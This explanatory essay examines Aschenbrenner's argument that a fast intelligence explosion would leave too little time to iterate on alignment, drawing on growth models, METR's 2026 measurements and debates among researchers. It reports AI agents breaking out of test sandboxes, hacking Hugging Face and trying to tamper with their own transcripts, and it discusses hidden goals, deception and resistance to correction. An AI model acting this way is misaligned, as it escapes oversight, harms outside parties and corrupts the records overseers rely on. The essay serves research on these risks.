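# Aligning AI through a fast intelligence explosion with little time to iterate

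## Aschenbrenner's argument about alignment during an intelligence explosion

Alignment means getting an AI system to reliably do what its developers intend, including keeping to basic limits such as not deceiving them. Researchers have mostly worked on it by iteration. They run a system, find a failure, fix the method and test the fix on the next system. An intelligence explosion, in which AI sharply accelerates its own progress by doing AI research, could leave little time for that cycle. Years of progress would happen in months, and systems far more capable than any person might exist before anyone had learned how the older methods fail.

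Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays published in June 2024. He had recently worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* recounts that OpenAI fired him in April 2024, by his account for seeking outside experts' comments on a safety document. He launched an AI investment fund alongside the series, and Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) cautioned that he was therefore not a disinterested party.

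### Why human feedback stops working

When Aschenbrenner wrote, the standard method for aligning chatbots was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate what the model does, and training makes well-rated behavior more likely and badly rated behavior less likely. Without this training, a language model has learned a lot from internet text but tends to answer a request with a jumble of similar text. RLHF teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, such as a request for help with a biological weapon.

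All of this depends on the rater's judgment. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, part of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner imagines a superhuman system that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented. The rater cannot tell whether the code contains a backdoor, a concealed way in for an attacker, so training can neither reward nor penalize it. More skilled raters only postpone the problem, and they were already getting expensive. Pay had risen from a few dollars for online crowd workers to about $100 an hour for people who could handle graduate-level science questions.

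In the chapter's second example, developers train a capable model, by trial and error over long stretches, to run a business and make money. Fraud sometimes makes money, so training will strengthen it along with every other profitable strategy. The developers want to use human feedback to add what Aschenbrenner calls side-constraints, such as not lying and not breaking the law. Once the raters can no longer follow what the model is doing, they can't penalize fraud, but training still rewards profit. Aschenbrenner does not claim to know how badly this would turn out, and he allows that such systems might be harmless by default. He also separates this problem from the question of whose values an AI should have, since developers would be unable to instill even a rule that everybody agreed on.

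OpenAI had said much the same a year earlier in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the founding statement of its Superalignment team. The statement lists Aschenbrenner as a contributor and concedes that RLHF will not scale to superintelligence because people cannot reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems. RLHF would have this limitation however fast AI progressed. With enough years, researchers might find a successor through ordinary research, but an intelligence explosion could leave them too little time.

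### A decade of research in a year

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote the passage with this condition in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. Aschenbrenner opens his chapter on the intelligence explosion with the same passage but ends the quotation just before the condition, which is in effect the subject of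 his alignment chapter.

Aschenbrenner gives his own version of Good's loop in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of Situational Awareness. He argues that AI only has to automate the job of an AI researcher to start the loop, not the whole economy. That job consists of reading papers, thinking of experiments, running them on a computer and interpreting the results. He supposes that by 2027 the fleets running AI models will contain tens of millions of chips (counted in equivalents of the A100, an Nvidia chip), each costing about a dollar an hour. At 2024 prices a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write, so the fleets could produce about a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, that output matches a little under 200 million people thinking day and night. Setting aside half the chips for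 experiments would leave roughly 100 million automated researchers, compared with a few hundred human ones at a leading laboratory. Aschenbrenner admits that the thinking rate is a guess, but even if it were far off, the automated researchers would still greatly outnumber the human ones.

Aschenbrenner then estimates what these researchers would achieve. Better algorithms had been tripling what a given amount of computing could do about every year, a gain of half an order of magnitude. Ten years at that rate gives five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000, and he thinks the automated workforce could achieve this in a year or less. He compares it to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likens to going from a preschooler to a smart high-school student, but this jump would start from systems already as good as expert researchers.

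Aschenbrenner expects research effort to grow about a millionfold but progress to speed up only tenfold, mainly because the automated researchers would have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments. The gains come from algorithms alone, so this is what Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* calls a software intelligence explosion. The other two types also need AI to improve chip technology or chip production.

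### The argument in four premises

Aschenbrenner presents the consequences for alignment as a list of worries. Arranged as an argument, they come to four premises:

1. AI systems may go from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman in less than a year.
2. Alignment methods that work at the start of that passage will fail by the end, when systems may have new architectures and reasoning that people cannot read.
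3. Over the same months, failures will go from trivial to catastrophic, so the first notable one may already be a disaster.
4. AI systems can help with alignment research, but their help may be untrustworthy or too slow.

The conclusion is that developers will have few chances to learn from their mistakes.

Aschenbrenner's "mainline expectation" is that the intelligence explosion will take a year, perhaps only a few months and at most a few years, once AI researchers are fully automated. He also sketches a slower path, on which partial automation speeds research up 1.5 to 2 times at first, then threefold, and reaches tenfold only in 2028 or 2029. His date has barely changed since. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence’ in 2028* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told his fund's investors in November 2026 to expect "full-on superintelligence" in 2028. However, *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*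 (晓静, 2026), a report for Tencent, says the letter's median forecast for 2027 is about three years' worth of progress in one year, not ten.

The methods would break down for two reasons. Raters could not follow the code, and AI systems would have done a decade of research that replaced the architectures and training methods themselves. Good had already asked, of machines designed by machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Aschenbrenner's example is visible reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. He expected the first human-level systems to think out loud in English, which would let developers catch a system that was planning to deceive them. But he argues that words are surely an inefficient medium for thought, and that a system at the end of the explosion would almost certainly reason through internal states that nobody can read.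 Developers would lose one of their best checks in the same year that they most needed it.

At the start of the intelligence explosion, an alignment failure is a chatbot saying a bad word, but by the end it could be a superintelligence that copies itself out of the company's data center and breaks into military systems. At an ordinary pace, developers would first meet intermediate failures, such as an agent committing fraud or an automated researcher faking a result, and learn from them. The stakes also depend on how widely AI is used. Aschenbrenner expects armed forces and other critical institutions to adopt it within a few years, because those that held back would lose to rivals that did not. If they adopted it more slowly, an early failure would do less damage. He also doubts that another kind of scare would make governments cautious in time. AI research may be easier to automate than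 laboratory biology, so the explosion could be under way before any AI-designed pathogen had frightened them.

Part of the worry about using AI systems for alignment research is that it is circular. Developers would be asking systems whose honesty they had not established whether the methods for making systems honest were working. Even if the systems were honest, their alignment research might fall behind capabilities, because test scores track progress in capabilities while alignment has few trusted measurements, and because an international race would pull effort toward capabilities. Aschenbrenner imagines the people in charge having to decide whether to go ahead with the next training run after a test has caught the system misbehaving and a small adjustment has made the misbehavior go away. The automated researchers say the numbers look good, nobody really understands why, and China has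 just stolen the model.

Aschenbrenner's conclusion weakens if any of his premises fails. If the transition took ten years, alignment would still be a hard research problem, but there would be time to work on it. He writes in *Situational Awareness* that if progress stays iterative and testing rigorous, "it should all be doable". If the old methods mostly carried over to new systems, a few fixes might be enough. If late failures could still be noticed and undone, people could keep learning from them. And trustworthy AI researchers working at many times human speed could fit years of trial and error into the same few months, which is why so much of his plan depends on them. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* later drew a similar conclusion about society at large, which by default would have no time for "extended deliberation and slow trial and error".

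### The default plan

Aschenbrenner calls his response the default plan, or muddling through. People would align systems somewhat smarter than themselves, and those systems would do the remaining alignment work. He does not expect people to solve alignment for a vast superintelligence directly.

Even that first step is harder than the one in OpenAI's founding statement, which aimed at a "roughly human-level" automated alignment researcher. Aschenbrenner thinks no system will be roughly human-level, because AI abilities are uneven. By the time a system matches a human researcher at its weakest skill, it will be much better than people at coding and mathematics. He compares supervising it to a bright high-school student supervising someone with a doctorate, and supervising true superintelligence to a first grader doing so.

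He proposes several empirical methods for crossing the smaller gap, none of which he thinks sufficient. The first relies on work being easier to judge than to produce. A paper that took months to write takes a couple of hours to assess, so expert raters can catch much of the misbehavior in a system somewhat smarter than they are. This advantage runs out as systems get smarter, and he notes that GPT-3 could not reliably detect bad behavior by GPT-4. In a second method, called scalable oversight, AI assistants help the raters evaluate work they couldn't evaluate alone. A person who could never find a bug in a million lines of code can check line 394,894 once an assistant has pointed to it. This helps when there is too much to read, but much less when the reader lacks the concepts, as a physicist who knew only Newtonian mechanics would with quantum mechanics.

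Aschenbrenner hopes that honesty will generalize, so that a model trained to be honest on questions people can check will stay honest on questions they can't. At OpenAI he had worked on an experiment testing this kind of generalization, in which a small model supervised a larger one. A more familiar example is that models trained with ratings of English answers also behave well in French.

The remaining methods are meant to show developers whether the earlier ones worked. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings. Aschenbrenner thinks fully reverse-engineering a neural network is unlikely to succeed, and he has more confidence in cruder tools, such as a lie detector built from a model's internal activity, or reading the model's visible reasoning for as long as it stays legible. In adversarial testing, researchers plant a hidden bad behavior in a model and see whether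 safety training removes it. Early results suggested that the behavior can survive.

If these methods produce systems that people have good reason to trust, those systems take over the remaining alignment research in the second stage, while other AI systems push capabilities forward. Aschenbrenner argues that laboratories should be willing to commit a large share of their computing power to this research. Before each further tenfold step, they would need very high confidence that their methods will hold for that step, and he wants them to treat approving a new generation as seriously as launching a military operation. The last part of the plan assumes that alignment will sometimes fail anyway, so it adds other layers of defense, including tight security, constant monitoring, and limits on what the systems can do and how developers train them.

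AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review*, written more than a year later, calls superalignment the most important part of the series but criticizes the hand-over from each generation to the next as a "dangerous telephone game". The comparison has some merit, because a model with an undetected flaw would help design the tests for the next generation. Aschenbrenner's only protection against this is the confidence he demands before every step.

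Aschenbrenner nonetheless says repeatedly that he is an optimist. He considers the problem solvable, has argued publicly against an AI pause, and ranks misaligned superintelligence below other dangers, including new weapons of mass destruction and authoritarian governments with superintelligence. His main evidence is that deep learning has so far tended to do what its developers meant, and that many easy experiments have yet to be done. Aaronson, his former teammate, praised the series in a blog post also titled *Situational Awareness*, but called his rebuttals on alignment "pretty weak", citing the argument that things have gone well so far. Aschenbrenner partly agrees. He warns in a footnote against extrapolating from current models to vastly superhuman ones, and his second premise explains why such extrapolation is unreliable.

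He has much less faith in the people and institutions that would carry out the plan. He counted only a few dozen researchers seriously working on the problem, and he saw no laboratory that had shown much willingness to give anything up for safety. He wants companies to be ready to delay a training run when the evidence looks bad. This is in slight tension with his opposition to a pause, although one company holding back at a dangerous moment differs from a general halt agreed in advance. The chapter ends with the line "We're counting way too much on luck here." Less than a month before he published it, OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and moved its remaining members to other research, as Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*.

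## How fast AI could go from human-level to far superhuman

Long before language models existed, people argued about takeoff speed, or how quickly AI would go from roughly human-level to far superhuman. In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated it on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a single project's AI might make itself vastly smarter in weeks or even hours. Hanson replied that growth has nearly always come from many people and firms trading many small innovations, and he doubted that one project could advance faster than all the others combined.

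Ten years later, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition that people could check. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At recent growth rates a doubling takes more than twenty years, so even a slow takeoff would bring faster growth than any in economic history. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because somebody would probably build a slightly worse version of any very powerful AI first, and that version would already be transforming the economy.

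Christiano's definition doesn't quite test Aschenbrenner's first premise, which is about what happens inside AI companies. A company could develop several generations of internal models before any of them visibly affected world output. For this reason, researchers have recently tried to model and measure the pace of AI progress directly.

### The growth model

Most of the models borrow an equation that economists use for innovation. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write it as

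dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, t is time, and dA/dt is the rate at which the software improves. E is the effective amount of research labor. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labor helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce improvements twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software gets better.

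While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI systems do all of it, E depends on A. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

where c is another constant, equal to k^λ. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, c · A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, this rate rises as the software improves, and progress speeds up. Researchers usually express the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research. Above 1, the growing workforce outruns the growing difficulty of new ideas. At exactly 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate, and below 1 each doubling takes longer than the last. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses r for the whole exponent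 1+λ−β, so his numbers differ, but the threshold is still 1.

Chan and colleagues give an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates that Ho and Whitfill made from the history of three subfields of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so every doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements alone double the efficiency of training. The second then takes about 3.4 months and the third about 2.6. The growth rate has to double a little over three times to become ten times as fast, which takes 8.5 doublings of A. Rounded up to nine, those doublings take about 17 months from full automation. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

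This start is less abrupt than the one Aschenbrenner describes. The AI systems make nine doublings in 17 months, which would have taken about 40 months at the old pace, whereas he expects ten years of progress in one year. But continuing the same calculation gives his 100,000-fold improvement before month 19, with nearly half of the doublings in the last six weeks. The equation does produce his explosion, but mostly at very fast growth rates, where it is least trustworthy. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested such models on growth of a few percent a year.

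Their example is cautious in starting at today's pace, with no jump when the automated workforce arrives, even though they estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers. But their value of λ looks high. Ord follows the usual assumption that λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. If r stays the same but λ is lowered to 1, β falls to about 0.72 and the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months.

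A bigger uncertainty is whether r exceeds 1 at all. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but their 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would fade. The data also come from years in which computing power and software improved together, so some gains credited to researchers may have come from more chips. With a fixed stock of chips, r would be lower. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which makes them too low. They also measure the number of researchers by counting paper authors, which can bias r in either direction.

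### What might slow the loop

The equation also leaves out everything researchers need besides their own labor. The most disputed omission is computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), used data on AI companies to test whether more researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, and the answer depended on how they modeled experiments. Researchers can largely substitute for chips if useful experiments can stay small, but a software intelligence explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better algorithms don't solve the problem in the second case, because they reduce the computing power each experiment needs but make the largest training runs effectively larger by the same proportion, so the experiments have to grow too.

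Chan and colleagues think no one yet knows which case is right. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at the frontier. But researchers already use very small models to predict how large ones behave, and automated researchers might get better at this.

Data is less of a problem for AI research than for most other subjects. The supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current rate of progress. But in mathematics and coding, models now learn from their own attempts whenever a computer can check the result. An AI agent working on AI research can change a training method and see fairly soon whether the change helped, while in biology it might have to wait for laboratory results. AI will therefore probably become superhuman at its own development well before it is superhuman at medicine.

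Some research tasks may be hard to automate, and the speed of the people doing them would then limit overall progress. Davidson and three co-authors showed in 2026 that sufficiently fast automation could in principle overcome such bottlenecks, but they modeled software and hardware research together, so their conclusion is less relevant to an explosion driven by software alone. Chan and colleagues found no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they would matter.

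Training runs can take three months or more. In the worked example, the third doubling has to take less time than that, and the ninth takes about two weeks. Developers can improve a finished model without training a new one from scratch, and more efficient training would shorten the runs. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much either could help.

Ord generalizes this last difficulty using the generation time, which is how long one AI generation takes to produce the next. The standard equation assumes continuous improvement, and whenever λ exceeds β, its curve becomes vertical on a definite date, about 19 months in for the example above. Nobody expects capabilities to become infinite, and modelers claim only that the curve might fit for a while before some limit sets in. Ord shows that growth can't head toward such a vertical line unless the generation time quickly shrinks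 toward zero, because the date of the line is the sum of all the generation times. If every generation takes at least three months, an endless series of them takes forever, however large each improvement is. But if the first takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the whole series takes six months.

AI capability can grow faster than exponentially without becoming infinite in a finite time. Ord's example is dA/dt = A log A, where capability (A) eventually overtakes every exponential curve. He expects a period of faster-than-exponential progress to end when developers can't shorten the time between AI generations any further.

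Aschenbrenner's premise requires only a year of very steep progress, not a curve that becomes vertical. If each generation took three months, that year would contain four generations. To reach a 100,000-fold improvement, each would have to be about 18 times better than its predecessor, which is two and a half years of progress in one step. Ord's mathematics allows this, but it would mean a few enormous jumps. For alignment, that could be worse than a smooth rise, because developers would never see the systems in between. Ord lists larger jumps per release among the dangers of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

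Davidson and Houlden tried to quantify these uncertainties in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (August 2025). They varied the initial jump in speed, the returns to research and the distance to the limits of software. They gave about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten. Aschenbrenner presents the second outcome as the most likely one, but Davidson and Houlden's estimates make it unlikely. Even three years of progress in one would put alignment researchers under severe time pressure.

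### What METR measured at Anthropic

Until late 2026, nearly all of this rested on old data and assumptions. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, then got unusual access to Anthropic, a leading AI company, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company, ending in late October, and did roughly the work of two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that the evaluators did not try the unreleased models themselves.

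METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The public part of the evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

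When METR counted models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4. That might mean the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Readers can't check much of this because, according to METR, Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the published report on the grounds that it could help competitors. Anthropic's policy includes an early warning threshold for AI-driven research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already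 crossed that threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

A doubled pace of progress implies that AI has had a much larger effect on researchers' productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the study, estimates that effect from the doubled pace. Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms, and training compute has not grown any faster, so algorithms must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times faster. She widens this to 2 to 3 times because it is unclear how much of the speedup is due to AI. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter about equally, labor must have increased by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up ideas faster, which raises her estimate to about 10 times. In informal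 polls, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. The agreement may be a coincidence, because METR treated those polls as very loose evidence and people often judge their own productivity poorly.

If Cotra is right, multiplying research labor tenfold has so far only doubled the pace of progress. That fits Aschenbrenner's expectation that most of the extra effort would be wasted, but it doesn't show whether faster progress will lead to further acceleration. If the pace doubled once and then held steady, a decade of progress would take five years.

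Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's study strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research completely, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of chips would stop extra labor from helping almost at once, but not the view he always found more plausible, that the shortage starts to hurt somewhat later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no clear bottlenecks ahead, but also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

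The whole speed-up may be a one-time benefit from the large-scale training of models to reason at length. In a comment on METR's study, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's scores also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024. That rise came from reasoning training, and coding agents were not yet good enough to have contributed. Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives this explanation some support, since it found acceleration in three of four capability measures and linked it to reasoning models.

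This explanation fits the public data about as well as METR's does, and it also fits the lower figure for the industry as a whole. METR partly accepts it for late 2025. The disagreement is about why progress was still fast in October 2026, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. One more year of data might settle the question, because a one-time benefit would leave the pace unchanged, while a feedback loop should push it well past double.

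### Forecasts and their critics

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions within a week of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI systems. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who has the shortest timelines in the group, had given only a 50% chance of the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029.

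They reached the new date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment, with no further acceleration, gives the second half of 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research done by AI gives late 2027, and extending its staff's reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the simulated futures in which AI has already sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, the speedup they infer from METR's result.

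The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use figures from one company and METR's study influenced the group most. The group's own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's settings, and they could not work out why it had been wrong. In *AI 2027*, a scenario they published in 2025, coding is fully automated and superintelligence follows within the year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the forecast pace, which they later revised to 75%, but they now put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario.

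Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Christiano, once the best-known defender of slow takeoff, now warns of very rapid progress very soon.

Ege Erdil is among those who still doubt that AI will go quickly from human-level to far superhuman. In a 2023 dialogue on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo's median guess was that AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs in about four years, while Erdil's was about forty. Erdil now gives roughly a 20% chance to the kind of transition Kokotajlo expects before 2029. He has long argued that researchers' thinking is only one input to progress, and that an AI workforce would be held back by chips and experiments. He and Kokotajlo disagree about what AI capabilities will develop inside the companies, and better evidence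 on the compute bottleneck should bring their views closer together.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan raise a different objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly and that AI may automate AI research. They mainly dispute the effect on the world, which they expect to depend on how fast people and organizations can change. Chan and colleagues similarly concede that even superhuman systems would have to wait for physical experiments, supply chains and regulators.

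Part of Kapoor and his co-authors' argument concerns capability. They see a widening gap between tasks with checkable answers, where AI does very well, and open-ended tasks, where it does much worse. They also don't assume that automated research leads to superintelligence. METR's estimate can't refute this because it covers only well-specified tasks. If choosing which problems to work on is the open-ended part of research, AI could speed up everything else and progress would still be limited by how quickly people make those choices.

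Their argument about slow adoption matters less for Aschenbrenner's premise. A hospital or ministry might take ten years to reorganize around AI, while a laboratory might go through several generations of AI systems in one year. Slow adoption would limit the damage from an early failure, but it would not give the laboratory more time to test each system before building the next.

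## Whether failures can be found and fixed before they become catastrophic

Lost time matters for alignment because researchers learn mostly from failures. A failure helps them only if someone notices it, people are still able to respond, and the fix also works on the next system. Aschenbrenner's second premise is that fixes will stop carrying over to new systems, and his third is that people may be unable to respond. He also expects failures to become harder to notice.

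### How much damage a failure can do before anyone fixes it

Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes when no handful of decisions matters much. Outcomes depend only on the system's average behavior over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. This requires, for example, that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. If they start trying to, retraining changes their behavior before they do anything irreversible.

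Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ (rho) be the largest loss a single decision can cause, k the delay, counted in decisions, before developers can train the system on what has happened, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the system's total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system, to at most a constant times ρk√T. The allowed average loss per decision then shrinks as the system keeps running, halving each time the number of decisions quadruples. But this bound is only useful if ρk, the most damage the system can do before developers can retrain it, is small compared with everything at stake.

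An intelligence explosion would make AI systems more capable, so they could do more harm with one decision. They would also work many times faster than people, so they would make more decisions before anyone could retrain them. At some point failures would go from low-stakes to high-stakes, meaning that people could no longer notice and repair them before they did lasting harm.

Low stakes don't guarantee safety either. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. Those steps can still add up to a very bad outcome if people can't understand what the AI systems are doing.

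Suppose it takes three months to find a failure, fix it and test the fix. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, AI software becomes about 1.6 times as efficient in that time. At ten times that pace, efficiency doubles about 6.7 times, and the software becomes about 100 times as efficient. The fix might still work on the new systems, but developers would have designed it for much weaker ones. Automated researchers might shorten the three months.

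Just noticing a failure can take longer than three months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed some transcripts, and Anthropic didn't discover the fourth case, from January 2026, until August. At ten times the pace, those seven months would include more than fifteen doublings, nearly as many as Aschenbrenner's whole 100,000-fold jump. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, so large searches are possible once people know what to look for.

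### The first critical try

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers will get only one chance to align an AI that could take over. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied alignment for two decades. MIRI's *The Problem* argues more briefly that developers can safely test their methods only on systems that couldn't take over if the methods failed. When they eventually run a system that could, the methods will have to work "on the first critical try, with little time to iterate", because nobody will be able to try again after a failure.

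MIRI doubts that success with weaker systems will tell developers much about stronger ones, because many of the problems don't appear until systems are capable enough to be dangerous. The first models to try deceiving their testers do it badly, which can lead observers to dismiss the whole problem. Training also works on observable behavior, and a system may obey only while obeying is useful to it. Penalizing signs of dangerous thinking may just teach the system to hide them.

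A capable system with the wrong goal would also have a reason to stop developers from changing that goal, since changing it would make it less likely to be achieved. The usual process of finding and fixing mistakes would then fail because the system would be working against it. MIRI compares testing weak systems to judging whether someone can be trusted with power by watching them hold it in a board game, when they know they are being watched.

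Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, has a milder version of the same worry. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, he said that companies' alignment plans could work, but that he expects a "phase shift" when systems pass human level and that all of today's data comes from before it. He gave an example from Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind around 2022. The team had trained it to avoid racist answers to factual questions. When they then taught it to write poetry, it still avoided racism in its answers but readily wrote racist poems. The team could change the training and try again, but that might not be possible after a serious enough alignment failure in a superhuman system.

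Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team and now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is more hopeful. "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models," he says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues in the same article that people can fail at alignment many times and still recover, because no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. New models cost a lot and improve fairly slowly during training, and progress from one to the next has so far been very smooth. He left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work.

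Leike leaves the question open, saying that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, agrees that overseeing systems smarter than people is the crucial problem and that nobody has yet seen how well current methods work for it.

Part of the disagreement is about how much capability increases from one model to the next. Leike and Garriga-Alonso expect small increases. The first model able to take over would then closely resemble one that developers had already studied, and the same methods would probably work on both. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, makes a similar point about AI systems that do alignment research. These systems would only have to align a slightly more capable successor, rather than a vast superintelligence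 straight away. On this view, the pessimists' case depends on a sudden jump in capability.

The pessimists' argument can hold even if capabilities improve gradually. A system with the wrong goals has a reason to behave well while developers can still stop it, and it loses that reason once they can't. A small gain in capability could therefore cause a large change in behavior that tests of the previous model wouldn't have predicted. But the system would have to keep its goals hidden through all its training and testing. Small steps help because they give developers more chances to catch an early model that hides its goals badly.

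Leike's reply gets weaker as AI progress speeds up. With a new generation every three months, three years of progress in one year would put each model nine months of progress ahead of the last. In Aschenbrenner's faster scenario, the gap would be two and a half years, and developers could no longer assume that each model would be much like the one before. The smooth record that Garriga-Alonso relies on comes from a period when people still did most of the research.

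### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on about 1,200 internal agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Chan and colleagues report that the agents communicated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorization and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to obtain private information. The agents also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity. The hack lasted several days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

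This was a break-in at a real company, but people discovered and investigated it, and nothing suggests it did lasting harm on a large scale. It counts against Aschenbrenner's fear that the first notable failure might already be a disaster, because developers met intermediate failures first, even though progress at one leading company had probably doubled in speed. But the attempt to alter the transcripts is a bad sign for future investigations, which will rely on the same kind of record.

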